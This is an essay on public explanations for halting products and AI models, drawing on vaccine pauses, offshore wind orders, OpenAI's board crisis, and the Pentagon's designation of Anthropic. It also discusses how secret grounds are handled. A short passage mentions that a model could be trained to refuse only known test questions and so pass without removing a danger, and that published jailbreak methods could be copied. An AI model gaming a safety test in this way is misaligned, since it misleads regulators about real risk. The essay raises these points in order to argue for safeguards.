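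The wording of an explanation matters too. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed the CDC's web page about the pause to two groups of unvaccinated adults, 557 people in all. More than 95% understood why the agencies had paused the vaccine, and about 85% found the page clear. But the page mentioned only "a small number of reports" of clots, without saying that there were six. When asked to guess the number, 69% of the more sceptical group and 47% of the other said 100 or more.

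The CDC presumably chose those words to reassure people, but "six" would have been more reassuring and more informative. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by writing that a model had helped "some users" plan cyberattacks. The samples were not representative, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole country.

### When frankness costs compliance

None of these surveys can separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the bad news, because every American who heard about the pause could also hear the reason for it. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same bad news and explain it to only one.

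Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested a closely related question in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, they compared vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine with messages that openly described its good or bad features. Openly describing bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories.

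Getting people to comply is different from keeping their trust. A health agency that cared only about this month's vaccinations might leave out bad news, though replacing it with vague reassurance apparently wouldn't lead more people to get vaccinated. If the agency expects to need the public's trust again, it should disclose the bad news.

A body that halts an AI system has less of a conflict between candor and its goal. It wants people to stop using the system, so frank bad news about the system supports its decision. It is harder for the body to admit facts that weaken its case, such as a test it couldn't repeat or a rival model with the same flaw. Petersen and colleagues didn't test such admissions.

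Admitting doubt can lower trust. In 2025 the CDC changed its public information on vaccines and autism to emphasise uncertainty instead of stating the scientific consensus. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read different versions of this information. The Microbiologist's *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines* reports that the uncertain wording made vaccines seem riskier and lowered trust in the CDC. The science on this question is fairly clear, so readers who trusted the agency less for presenting it as uncertain were arguably right. The Federal Aviation Administration was also cautious about the cause of the crashes when it grounded the 737 MAX, but its evidence really was limited.

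### The AstraZeneca suspensions

In mid-March 2021, many European governments suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots, while others kept using it, so researchers could compare the two groups. Most of the suspensions ended about a week later, after the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator, announced on 18 March that the vaccine was safe.

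*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) uses difference-in-differences to test whether vaccination slowed more in 19 countries that paused the vaccine than in nine that didn't. First doses of any COVID-19 vaccine were 0.52% lower in the countries that paused, and full vaccination was 1.49% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant (P = 0.86 and 0.39).

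This could mean that the pauses did no harm, perhaps because they were short and ministers called them precautionary. But people in the nine other countries read the same news and may have become just as nervous, so the comparison could miss harm that occurred everywhere. Vaccines were also scarce that spring, and a country with more volunteers than doses can lose some volunteers without giving fewer injections. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for supply, but that may not fully solve the problem.

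*Information and vaccine hesitancy* analysed survey answers from more than 35,000 people in 28 countries and found that the AstraZeneca controversy increased hesitancy. But its contribution was relatively small, because hesitancy had been growing steadily since the vaccination campaign began.

Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions*, compared people in and around Luxembourg who answered a survey just before the EMA's explanatory statement with people who answered just after it. Willingness to be vaccinated had been falling steeply but recovered substantially after the statement.

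It is hard to tell whether the EMA's explanation caused this, because most countries brought the vaccine back at almost the same time. People may have been reassured by the agency's reasons, by its conclusion, or by seeing their government use the vaccine again. Similarly, if a poll had found that Americans felt better about AI regulation on 1 July, when Anthropic's Fable 5 returned, nobody could have told whether an explanation had persuaded them or they were just pleased to have the model back.

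### An experiment on AI halts

Pollsters often ask whether people want governments to regulate AI and whom they trust to do it, but the answers don't show how people would react to a halt, let alone to different explanations of one. In related research on AI as a decision-maker, Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* examines how giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. However, a person who wants to know why an AI system refused them a permit is in a different position from someone asking why a minister shut the system down.

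An experiment on AI halts would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell participants that a minister had suspended a popular model, and randomly show each of them one of four notices:

| Version | Notice |
|---|---|
| No reason | "The minister has suspended Model Q." |
| Empty reason | "The minister has suspended Model Q because public safety requires its suspension." |
| Weak reason | "One user reported that Model Q helped plan an attack on a water plant. We could not repeat this." |
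| Strong reason | "Model Q wrote working attack code in 41 of 50 tests. Three rival models did not." |

Participants would then say whether they accepted the halt and trusted the minister, how dangerous they thought the model was, and whether they would try to get around the ban. The researchers should ask beforehand how much people trust the government and how often they use AI, since both could easily affect the answers more than the notice does. A week later, they could tell half the participants that the danger had been real and the other half that it was a false alarm, then repeat the questions. This would show whether an honest explanation helps a regulator keep public trust when it turns out to be wrong.

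The sample would need to be large. Suppose half of the people who see no reason accept the halt, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. They would need about 1,560 people per notice, or roughly 6,250 in total, about four times as many as in the Dutch study.

The comparison between the weak and strong reasons would be the most useful. If people accepted both equally, a regulator could win trust it hadn't earned, and experts would have to check its reasons. If people found the strong reason much more convincing, publishing reasons would reward regulators with good evidence, but those with weak evidence would tend to stay silent if they had the choice.

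A real halt would provide better evidence than a hypothetical one. When a developer has to take a model offline, it could randomly show each user either a one-sentence notice or a full page of reasons. The notice would link to the full page so that everyone could read the reasons. Researchers could then count how many people in each group read the full page, how many complained, and how many tried to reach the model through a foreign connection.

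## Are unexplained stops more likely to be reversed?

Unexplained stops are probably more likely to be reversed, at least where courts apply ordinary administrative law, but the evidence consists of about a dozen prominent cases. Courts or outside pressure ended most of the unexplained stops, and the companies had to change little or nothing. Regulators usually ended explained stops themselves after the companies had made changes. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic is the hardest case to fit this pattern, because one court threw it out and another upheld it.

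In a reversal, a court or the body itself undoes a stop although the addressee hasn't fixed what the body complained about. In a planned lifting, the body announces what has to change, and the stop ends once the addressee has changed it. A planned lifting is a success for the body, so counting it as a reversal would make regulators look much more error-prone than they are. The June halt of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 falls between the two, since Anthropic made changes but the government never published its conditions.

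The lengths in the table run from the announcement to the day the stop lost its effect, even if a lawsuit continued afterwards.

| Stop | Said publicly at the time | Length | Who ended it | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi listing, 2021 | Its name on a list | 57 days | A court | Thin evidence, statute misread |
| Luokung listing, 2021 | Its name on a list | 111 days | A court | Much the same |
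| Sam Altman's dismissal, 2023 | "Not consistently candid" with the board | 5 days | OpenAI's board | Pressure from staff and investors |
| Empire Wind, April 2025 | Earlier officials had rushed its approval | 33 days | The government | Lobbying and a reported deal |
| Revolution Wind, August 2025 | National security concerns | 31 days | A court | No factual findings |
| Five wind projects, December 2025 | Risks described in classified reports | 21 to 42 days | Courts | Developers likely to win |
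| Anthropic, first designation, 2026 | Angry posts, no findings | 27 days | A court | Retaliation, no notice, poor reasons |
| Anthropic, second designation, 2026 | The same posts | In force in November | Nobody | An appeals court upheld it |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Nothing official | 18 days | The government | Anthropic's concessions |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Alleged breaches, then conditions | 29 days | The regulator | OpenAI met the main conditions |
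| Meta's AI training in Brazil, 2024 | Alleged breaches and risks to children | 59 days | The regulator | Meta agreed to a compliance plan |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Gaps in its privacy protections | 72 days | The regulator | DeepSeek made changes |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Sexual deepfakes | 22 days | The government | Written commitments from X |

Explaining a stop made no obvious difference to how long it lasted. Explained and unexplained stops did differ in who ended them and in what the party ordered to stop had to do first.

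### Offshore wind

On 22 August 2025 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, part of the US Interior Department, ordered the Danish company Ørsted to stop building Revolution Wind, a 65-turbine wind farm off Rhode Island. The project was 80% complete, according to E&E News' *Judge overturns stop-work order for Revolution Wind*. The bureau mentioned national security and other uses of the sea but did not explain how the wind farm threatened either.

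A month later Judge Royce Lamberth let work resume. He said in a ruling quoted by News From The States that the bureau "does not point to any factual findings". He said the bureau had not shown why it thought either concern applied to Revolution Wind, or why the problem was serious enough to stop work at once. He also noted that officials had spent years reviewing the same issues before approving the project.

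A White House spokesperson said the ruling "will not be the final say on ...", according to Bloomberg Government's *Orsted Venture Wins Court Ruling to Restart Wind Farm Work*. Three months later the Interior Department paused Revolution Wind again, along with four other projects, this time on a more definite ground. The department's *The Trump Administration Protects U.S. National Security by Pausing Offshore Wind Leases* (2025) cited classified reports that the Pentagon had recently completed. The concern was radar interference, according to the National Law Review.

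The pause was to last 90 days, so it looked like a provisional order. But the letters to the developers, quoted in Saving Seafood (2026), were similar. They referred to "the rapid evolution of relevant adversary technologies" and warned of irreparable harm to the country. A developer could not tell from its letter what was wrong with its turbines. The developers had gone through a Pentagon review when they first applied for permission, and the letters did not explain why the safeguards they agreed to then were no longer enough.

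*Recent Developments in U.S. Offshore Wind* (Sive, Paget & Riesel, 2026) records that all five had won injunctions by 2 February 2026. One judge noticed that Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, could keep running its 44 finished turbines but could not complete the other 18. He thought this was irrational if the danger came from turbines in operation. The government might have had an answer, for example that 62 turbines interfere with radar much more than 44 do, but it had not given one.

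These were preliminary rulings. The judges decided that the developers would probably win, not that they had won. And unexplained wind orders did not always end in court. The government had stopped another project, Empire Wind, in April 2025 and let it resume in May after a month of heavy lobbying and reported deal-making, according to Canary Media's *Revolution Wind’s stop-work order has been lifted. What happens next?*

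### Xiaomi and Luokung

In January 2021, during the last week of Donald Trump's first term, the Pentagon added the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung to a list of Chinese military companies. The listing would soon have barred Americans from buying their shares. The Pentagon published the names without explaining why it had listed each company.

Xiaomi sued, and the Pentagon had to produce its memo. The case against the company rested mainly on its heavy investment in 5G and AI and on a state award for entrepreneurs that its founder, Lei Jun, had received. Judge Rudolph Contreras found this evidence insufficient and thought the Pentagon had misread the statute. He also doubted that weighty security interests were at stake, because the Pentagon had not used this power for almost two decades. He blocked the listing on 12 March, three days before the investment ban was due to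 start, and the government gave up the case in May. Luokung won a similar injunction on 5 May.

The Pentagon had reasons for listing Xiaomi, but they were bad. If it had published them in January, journalists would have mocked the award and Xiaomi would probably have won sooner. So it is hard to blame the reversal on the Pentagon's silence. The weak evidence could explain both why the Pentagon said so little and why it lost.

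### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the company's chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023. The board was using its strongest power over an AI company, although this was not a halt order. It explained the decision in about a sentence, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with its members, which had made it harder for them to do their job.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. They complained that the board had never given them written evidence for its allegations. Emmett Shear, the board's new interim chief executive, reportedly planned to leave too unless the board could document its reasons. By late Tuesday Altman had an agreement to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were set to leave the board.

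One of those directors, Helen Toner, gave a much fuller explanation the following May. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These reasons came after the fact, but they were specific enough to check and dispute. A law firm's review, finished in March 2024, concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman but that his conduct did not require them to remove him.

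The dismissal might not have lasted even if Toner's account had come out on the Friday. Some employees might have hesitated before signing, but many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. They had strong reasons to want Altman back whatever he had told the board. A better explanation might have given the directors a few more days, or led to a compromise in which some of them kept their seats.

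### Orders that told the company what to change

Italy's order against ChatGPT ended much more calmly. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April 2023, two days before the data protection authority's deadline, after making most of the changes the authority had publicly listed. The authority allowed proper age checks to come later.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, followed a similar course. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts or be fined 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Its published reasons were that Meta had relied on the wrong legal basis, told users too little, made it too hard for them to object, and used children's data without enough protection. Meta objected, and switched off some of its AI tools in Brazil while it negotiated. On 30 August the authority let the training resume under a plan in which Meta would notify users, simplify the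 form for objecting and leave out the data of anyone under 18.

Each company got its product back without having to concede that the order was right. Each could work out what it would have to give up in return, and the regulator got changes it could show the public.

Regulators' actions against DeepSeek and Grok mostly ended after the companies made or promised changes. South Korea's privacy regulator found gaps in how DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, handled personal data. DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads in February 2025 and resumed them in April after making changes. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both countries restored access within about three weeks after X promised safeguards, and Indonesia warned that it would block Grok again if the problem returned.

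These regulators had an easier job than the officials in the American cases. They objected to things the public could see, such as a missing privacy notice or images on X, so they had no secrets to protect. The companies could also fix most of the problems without abandoning the product.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate government systems. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from doing business with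 Anthropic. Ordinary customers could still use Claude, so the halt was only partial.

Trump publicly called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". But the formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March contained no facts about the supposed risk. Those were in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract. Anthropic (2026) told an appeals court that it did not receive the underlying determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

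Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

**California.** Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims on 27 August. The August ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), examines the government's reasons in detail.

Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not do either once the Pentagon had installed a model, and the government did not contest this. Michael repeated the fear in a statement to the court on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might poison a future version of the model. Many software suppliers could do that, so the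 lawyers had to add that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic.

Lin also noted that Michael finished his memo on the first working day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic a hostile company, Michael emailed its chief executive about the contract to say "I think we are very close here". The statute requires the Secretary to decide that no milder measure would work. Hegseth had written that none would, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one.

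She concluded that the designation was arbitrary, that the stated reasons looked like a pretext, and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", she wrote. The government asked her to send the designation back for better reasons and leave it in force meanwhile. She refused, partly because the government had gone five months without the designation and could not point to any harm.

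Lin's findings also support the argument that giving reasons catches mistakes. She thought the Pentagon had badly misunderstood how Claude works, and that Anthropic "could have readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if anyone had told it about the concern beforehand.

In the other case, the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war.

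In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. These had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would do what it needed.

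Lin had considered similar incidents and thought they proved very little. The refusals she discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation abroad.

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two statutes. The statute in Lin's case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, so the Pentagon needed some reason to think that Anthropic might commit sabotage. The other covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas read this to include a supplier that openly limits what its product will do. On his reading, Anthropic's motives didn't matter, and its published restrictions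 were most of the evidence the Pentagon needed.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about people who subvert systems by deception, and that under the majority's reading any contractor able to enforce its own contract terms could count as a security risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes the same complaint. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had backed Anthropic in the case, but its worry seems reasonable because software licences routinely forbid some uses.

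The judges in Washington also required less of the government on procedure. The statute they applied lets the Pentagon act first and give notice later when the need is urgent. They held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then given the company a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had confirmed its decision in June, after hearing from Anthropic. According to MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026), the Pentagon now claimed that the designation had never depended on whether Anthropic could reach models already in use. Anthropic called this revisionist. If Anthropic was right, the Pentagon had dropped its weakest reason before the judges ruled.

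Neither ruling cancels the other. The Pentagon told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports. The government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case it had lost, and as of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

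### How silence could lead to a reversal

The clearest way a lack of explanation can lead to reversal is through the courts. The Chenery rule bars an agency from defending a decision with reasons it gives later, so an agency that gave almost no grounds at the time has little to rely on, as happened with the first Revolution Wind order. The export statute's exemption largely ruled out this kind of challenge to the June halt.

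When a body gives no reasons, its supporters also can't defend its decision. Employees who distrusted Altman could not explain to their colleagues what he had done, because they didn't know. In June, House members of the President's own party had to ask the Commerce Department for its reasons. How much this matters depends on the body. OpenAI's board would have had no company left to govern if the staff had walked out, whereas a government can enforce an unpopular order for months with hardly any defenders.

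People also tend to guess at a motive when officials don't give a reason. Trump had attacked offshore wind for years, so when his administration stopped a nearly finished wind farm over unspecified security concerns, many people assumed the real reason was his dislike of wind farms. A detailed security finding would not have convinced everyone, but people could have discussed the finding instead of his motives.

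Public statements can hurt the government's case more than silence, though. Lin used Hegseth's and Trump's posts as evidence that they wanted to punish Anthropic. The posts did so much damage because they contained insults and a demand for unrestricted access, with no evidence of sabotage. A two-page explanation like the Federal Aviation Administration's order on the 737 MAX would have been much harder to use against the government, so lawyers need not conclude from the ruling that officials should say as little as possible.

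The last route is the stopped company's decision whether to sue. Ørsted was reportedly losing more than $2 million a day on Revolution Wind, and the bureau had not named any change that would let it resume, so it had little to lose by suing. OpenAI had a list of fairly cheap changes and a date, so a lawsuit would have cost it more than compliance. Regulators can benefit from publishing the conditions for lifting a stop, because they give the company an alternative to suing, but only if the company can accept them. Anthropic knew exactly what the Pentagon wanted and sued anyway, because it would not give up its two restrictions.

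### Unexplained orders that survive

Many poorly explained decisions last for years. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon put the drone maker DJI on its list of Chinese military companies in October 2022 without warning, then listed it again in 2024 and 2025. The Pentagon gave no reason in the 2025 list, although it did send DJI a report.

Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors, won an appeal over the same list in August 2026. The judges agreed that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. But they found only procedural errors, so they sent the listing back and left it in force. Lin distinguished the case from Anthropic's because the Pentagon had also made substantive errors about Anthropic.

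Some private orders become public rules. In August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia in an "is-informed" letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. The public learned of the letter from Nvidia, which had to warn its investors. Six weeks later the department published general rules with a long explanation. If it had quietly dropped the controls, the letter would look like another unexplained order that was reversed.

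Giving reasons also does not save an order that has some other defect. In September 2020 the Commerce Department announced that it would ban downloads of two Chinese apps, TikTok and WeChat, and explained that China's government could use them to collect Americans' data. Judges blocked both bans before they took effect. In TikTok's case the main problem was that the statute does not let the government restrict personal communications or the exchange of information, which a longer explanation would not have fixed.

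The cases in the table can't show how often unexplained stops are reversed, because nobody chose them at random. Suppose agencies issue 200 unexplained orders and 20 are reversed, a rate of 10%. If journalists report all 20 reversals but only nine of the 180 orders that survive, a researcher who relies on the news will calculate a reversal rate of 69% (20 of 29). Is-informed letters are especially likely to be missing from such a count, because a company that obeys one may never mention it.

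Part of the contrast with explained stops also comes from the definitions. A planned lifting requires published conditions, which are part of a statement of reasons, so a stop with no explanation can never end in one. A fairer test is whether the addressee had to change anything. The difference mostly remains under that test, since the wind developers, Xiaomi and Luokung changed nothing, while OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and X all did. But Anthropic joins the companies that made changes for the June halt, because it built a new filter.

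The strength of the evidence is harder to account for. Officials who have good evidence like to publish it, while those with weak evidence may hope to avoid questions. Orders based on weak evidence would then tend to be unexplained and later reversed, even if withholding the reasons did not itself make reversal more likely. To isolate the effect of giving reasons, a researcher would need to compare explained and unexplained orders backed by equally good evidence.

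The two designations of Anthropic come closest to a controlled comparison, but they differ in their legal basis rather than in how much was explained. Hegseth made both in the same week and told the company equally little each time. Within a month, a judge blocked the designation that required evidence of an adversary. The other, which Katsas could uphold based on the company's own published restrictions, was still in force in November.

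## What if the reasons are secret, dangerous or commercially sensitive?

Officials often imply that they would explain a stop if they could. When the Interior Department paused five wind farms, for example, it cited classified reports and did not tell the developers what was wrong with their turbines. A body that halts an AI system will sometimes know things it should not publish, but a secret rarely affects all five parts of a statement of reasons.

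### Four grounds for silence

A body might withhold its reasons because publishing them would teach people to misuse the model, reveal intelligence sources, expose trade secrets, or cause panic or market damage. It can still nearly always publish the legal power it used and the standard it applied. The table shows what it could say about the other three parts.

| Ground | Facts found | Link | Lifting conditions |
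|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Test results, without the method | In general terms | The pass mark, without the test questions |
| Intelligence sources | The danger, without how officials learned of it | In general terms, and sometimes very thin | Usually all |
| Trade secrets | What the model did, without how it works inside | Nearly all | Usually all |
| Panic or market damage | Nearly all, perhaps a few hours late | All | All |

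Officials have the clearest case for withholding their reasons when publishing them would teach people how to misuse the model. Anyone can copy a published method of getting past safeguards, and it may work on other models that are still online. Publishing only how often the method worked, such as "41 of 50 attempts", reveals much less, but it still confirms that a method exists, so officials should warn rival developers first. They should also keep their test questions private, because otherwise the developer could train the model to refuse just those questions and pass the test without removing the danger.

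Some dangers justify withholding more detail than others. If a model helped with a biological weapon, even naming the step it helped with could show a novice where to look. A regulator could still say that the model gave novices substantial help, and report how much better they did with it than with an ordinary search engine.

Intelligence is harder to summarise because a precise fact can point to its source. If a government quotes a remark from a four-person meeting, there are only a few suspects. Officials can usually describe a danger without explaining how they know about it, but then readers can't judge how reliable the information is.

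A statement of reasons rarely needs to reveal a developer's trade secrets, such as how it trained the model, because the danger lies in what the model does. The developer can also agree to publish a secret if silence would hurt it more. But a bad test result isn't a trade secret just because publishing it would cost the company sales. In the United States, the consumer product regulator has to consult companies before naming their products, which shows how easily protecting a company can delay a warning. Officials have better reason to protect companies that did nothing to prompt the order. For example, if they tested a rival's model for comparison, they could call it "a comparable model" instead of naming it.

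Fear of panic is the weakest ground for secrecy, at least for a popular hosted model. Users notice within minutes that the model is unavailable, and investors start guessing why. Withholding the reasons then mainly helps people who have heard them privately and can trade on them. Publishing the reasons to everyone at once, after the stock market closes, would avoid most of the problem.

There is an exception when publishing the information would itself cause harm. If criminals had used a model to break into a bank, naming the bank might start a run on it. The US Federal Reserve has a similar worry about banks that borrow from its discount window, a source of short-term loans, so it waits about two years after a loan to publish the borrower's name. A regulator could likewise withhold the bank's name and publish everything else.

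### Unclassified evidence and the gist

Courts have dealt with secret reasons mostly in intelligence cases, asking mainly what the government owes the person it acted against. American judges start by separating classified evidence from the rest.

In the Ralls case, about wind farm projects near a Navy site, the D.C. Circuit ruled that national security justified withholding only the classified evidence, and that the government had to share the unclassified evidence with the company. The company had already met officials, given them a presentation and answered their questions. The judges thought this was plainly not enough, because nobody had told the company what the officials were worried about, so it could not address their concerns.

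A lower court then ordered the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which had advised the President to block the deal, to hand over its unclassified information and findings. CFIUS had to make a new recommendation after the company replied in writing, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

The weakness of this approach is that the government decides what to classify. If it classifies everything, the company gets notice of the order but no evidence.

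European judges have set a minimum level of disclosure that applies even when the reasons are classified. In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a French and Algerian citizen who had lived in Britain for 15 years and had a British wife. The Home Secretary had refused to let him back into the country in 2006. A British tribunal acknowledged that the government had told him little of the case against him and nothing about "the critical issues", but dismissed his appeal for reasons it gave only in a secret judgment.

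The Court separated the grounds for a decision from the evidence for them. A government can withhold evidence that would endanger somebody's life or reveal how its investigators work, but it must always tell the person affected the "essence" of the grounds. It also has to prove that disclosing more would harm national security. If a judge rejects that claim and the government still withholds the material, the judge decides the case without it.

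When the case returned to Britain, the Court of Appeal held that the need to keep evidence confidential could not justify hiding the essence of the grounds, according to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014).

A summary of secret grounds that lets the affected person answer them is called a gist. The House of Lords explained how specific a gist must be in Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (2009), a case about control orders, which restricted the movements of people whom the government suspected of terrorism but could not prosecute. Following a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights, the judges held that a suspect must know enough about the allegations to tell his lawyers how to answer them. If the government disclosed only "general assertions" and relied on secret evidence for the rest, the hearing was unfair however strong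 that evidence was.

The European judges gave the example of several suspects accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. A suspect who had been elsewhere could prove it without learning who had informed on him. By this standard, Lutnick's letter of 12 June was inadequate, because it mentioned a risk from foreign military intelligence but apparently no event that Anthropic could check.

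Lord Hoffmann agreed that the British judges had to follow the European ruling, but thought it was wrong and might destroy the control order system. He accepted that a case that seems unanswerable sometimes collapses when the accused replies. In his experience this was rare, and he did not think the risk justified letting dangerous people go free whenever the government could not safely reveal its case.

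Lord Phillips partly agreed that such mistakes would be rare. He still favoured a firm rule, because judges could not always tell when a suspect had an innocent explanation. He also thought the suspect's family and friends would resent an unexplained punishment, and that the wider public should not have to take justice "on trust".

The firm rule has limits. A few months later, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AS*, Mr Justice Collins had to hold a two-day hearing on whether the government should tell one suspect more. British courts also don't require a gist in every kind of case. In 2010 the Court of Appeal required one for Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the government had cut off from British finance. But in 2011 the Supreme Court did not require one for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. An AI company whose main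 product the government had halted would be in a position more like the bank's.

None of these rulings entitles the public to a gist. But if officials can safely give a gist to a suspected terrorist, publishing it should add little risk to security. Officials might still need to remove personal details or another company's trade secrets.

### Judges and special advocates

A judge can check for exaggerated claims of secrecy by reading the evidence that the addressee can't see. In 2013 the British government persuaded the Supreme Court to read a secret judgment about Bank Mellat in the Court's first closed hearing. The judges concluded that nothing in the secret judgment could have affected their reasoning, and the bank won.

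A judge who reads secret evidence without the other side present hears only one side's explanation of it. In an AI case, the evidence might be a model's answer that alarms a lawyer but that a programmer would consider useless. The judge would also need to know whether other models give the same answer.

Britain tries to solve this with special advocates, security-cleared barristers who argue for the person who can't see the evidence. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, describes the procedure in the UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure*. It works roughly like this:

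1. The special advocate talks freely with the client until the government hands over the secret material.
2. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to tell the client anything about the case, and the government can object. The client can still send information, but the advocate can only acknowledge receiving it.
3. In the closed hearing, the advocate argues that the government should disclose more, questions its witnesses and looks for gaps in its evidence.

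If a client has two special advocates, the government can show the secret material to one first, so that the other can talk to the client for longer.

In the AF case, the special advocates told the House of Lords that they could usually test whether evidence was reliable and consistent. They could not supply an explanation that only their client knew. In an AI case, an advocate could notice that officials had tried a jailbreak only five times, but could not ask the developer's engineers whether the attack code would work. A regulator could instead show its evidence to a few of the developer's staff with security clearances. These staff would understand the evidence better than an advocate would, though they could not discuss it with most of their colleagues.

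The British system also depends on lawyers who have become unhappy with it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) describes a joint submission from 33 special advocates, who together had worked on every case under the 2013 law that extended secret hearings to ordinary civil claims. They complained that officials had objected to them discussing the system in public. Parliament had required a review of the law after its first five years, which ended in June 2018, but the government did not announce one until February 2021.

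Special advocates were still dissatisfied after Ouseley's review. In 2024, 25 of them told the attorney general that they would take no new cases until the government fixed the system's defects, including problems with staffing and training, according to The Pensive Quill (2024), a blog. The UK government replied that secret hearings properly balance open justice against national security. In *Washed-up*, a special advocate's response to the government, McCullough (2024) asked for concrete measures instead of more declarations of intent. A country that copied this system for AI halts would need to pay for enough advocates and for technical experts to help them.

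### Redactions that need their own reasons

A body can also publish its reasons with parts blacked out. Officials might use this to hide whatever embarrasses them, so someone else needs to check each redaction.

In the British tribunal that heard ZZ's case, a minister who blacks out part of a document must give the tribunal the full version and explain the redactions. The tribunal then decides which redactions to allow. If the minister refuses to disclose material after being told to, the tribunal can stop him from relying on it. This gives officials a reason to disclose what they can, because they may lose the use of their best evidence if they withhold it on weak grounds.

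But the tribunal must let the minister withhold material if disclosure would be contrary to the public interest, and need only consider requiring a summary. Ouseley's report describes a similar rule for ordinary civil cases, in which a court must let the government withhold material if disclosure would damage national security. The civil rule does not require the court to weigh that damage against the benefit of disclosure, so on its face it lets a small harm to security outweigh a large public interest in knowing.

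The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require justifications for redactions in AI safety reports and let the Commerce Department set standards for them.

A requirement to justify redactions is of little use if officials accept vague justifications. American officials who classify a document must give a reason, but they can do this by citing a category in an executive order, such as "section 1.4(b)", from which a reader learns almost nothing. A better note might read, "We have removed 60 words that describe how our testers got past the safeguards." Readers would then know what kind of information was missing, and a reviewer with access to the full text could check the claim.

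### Publishing later

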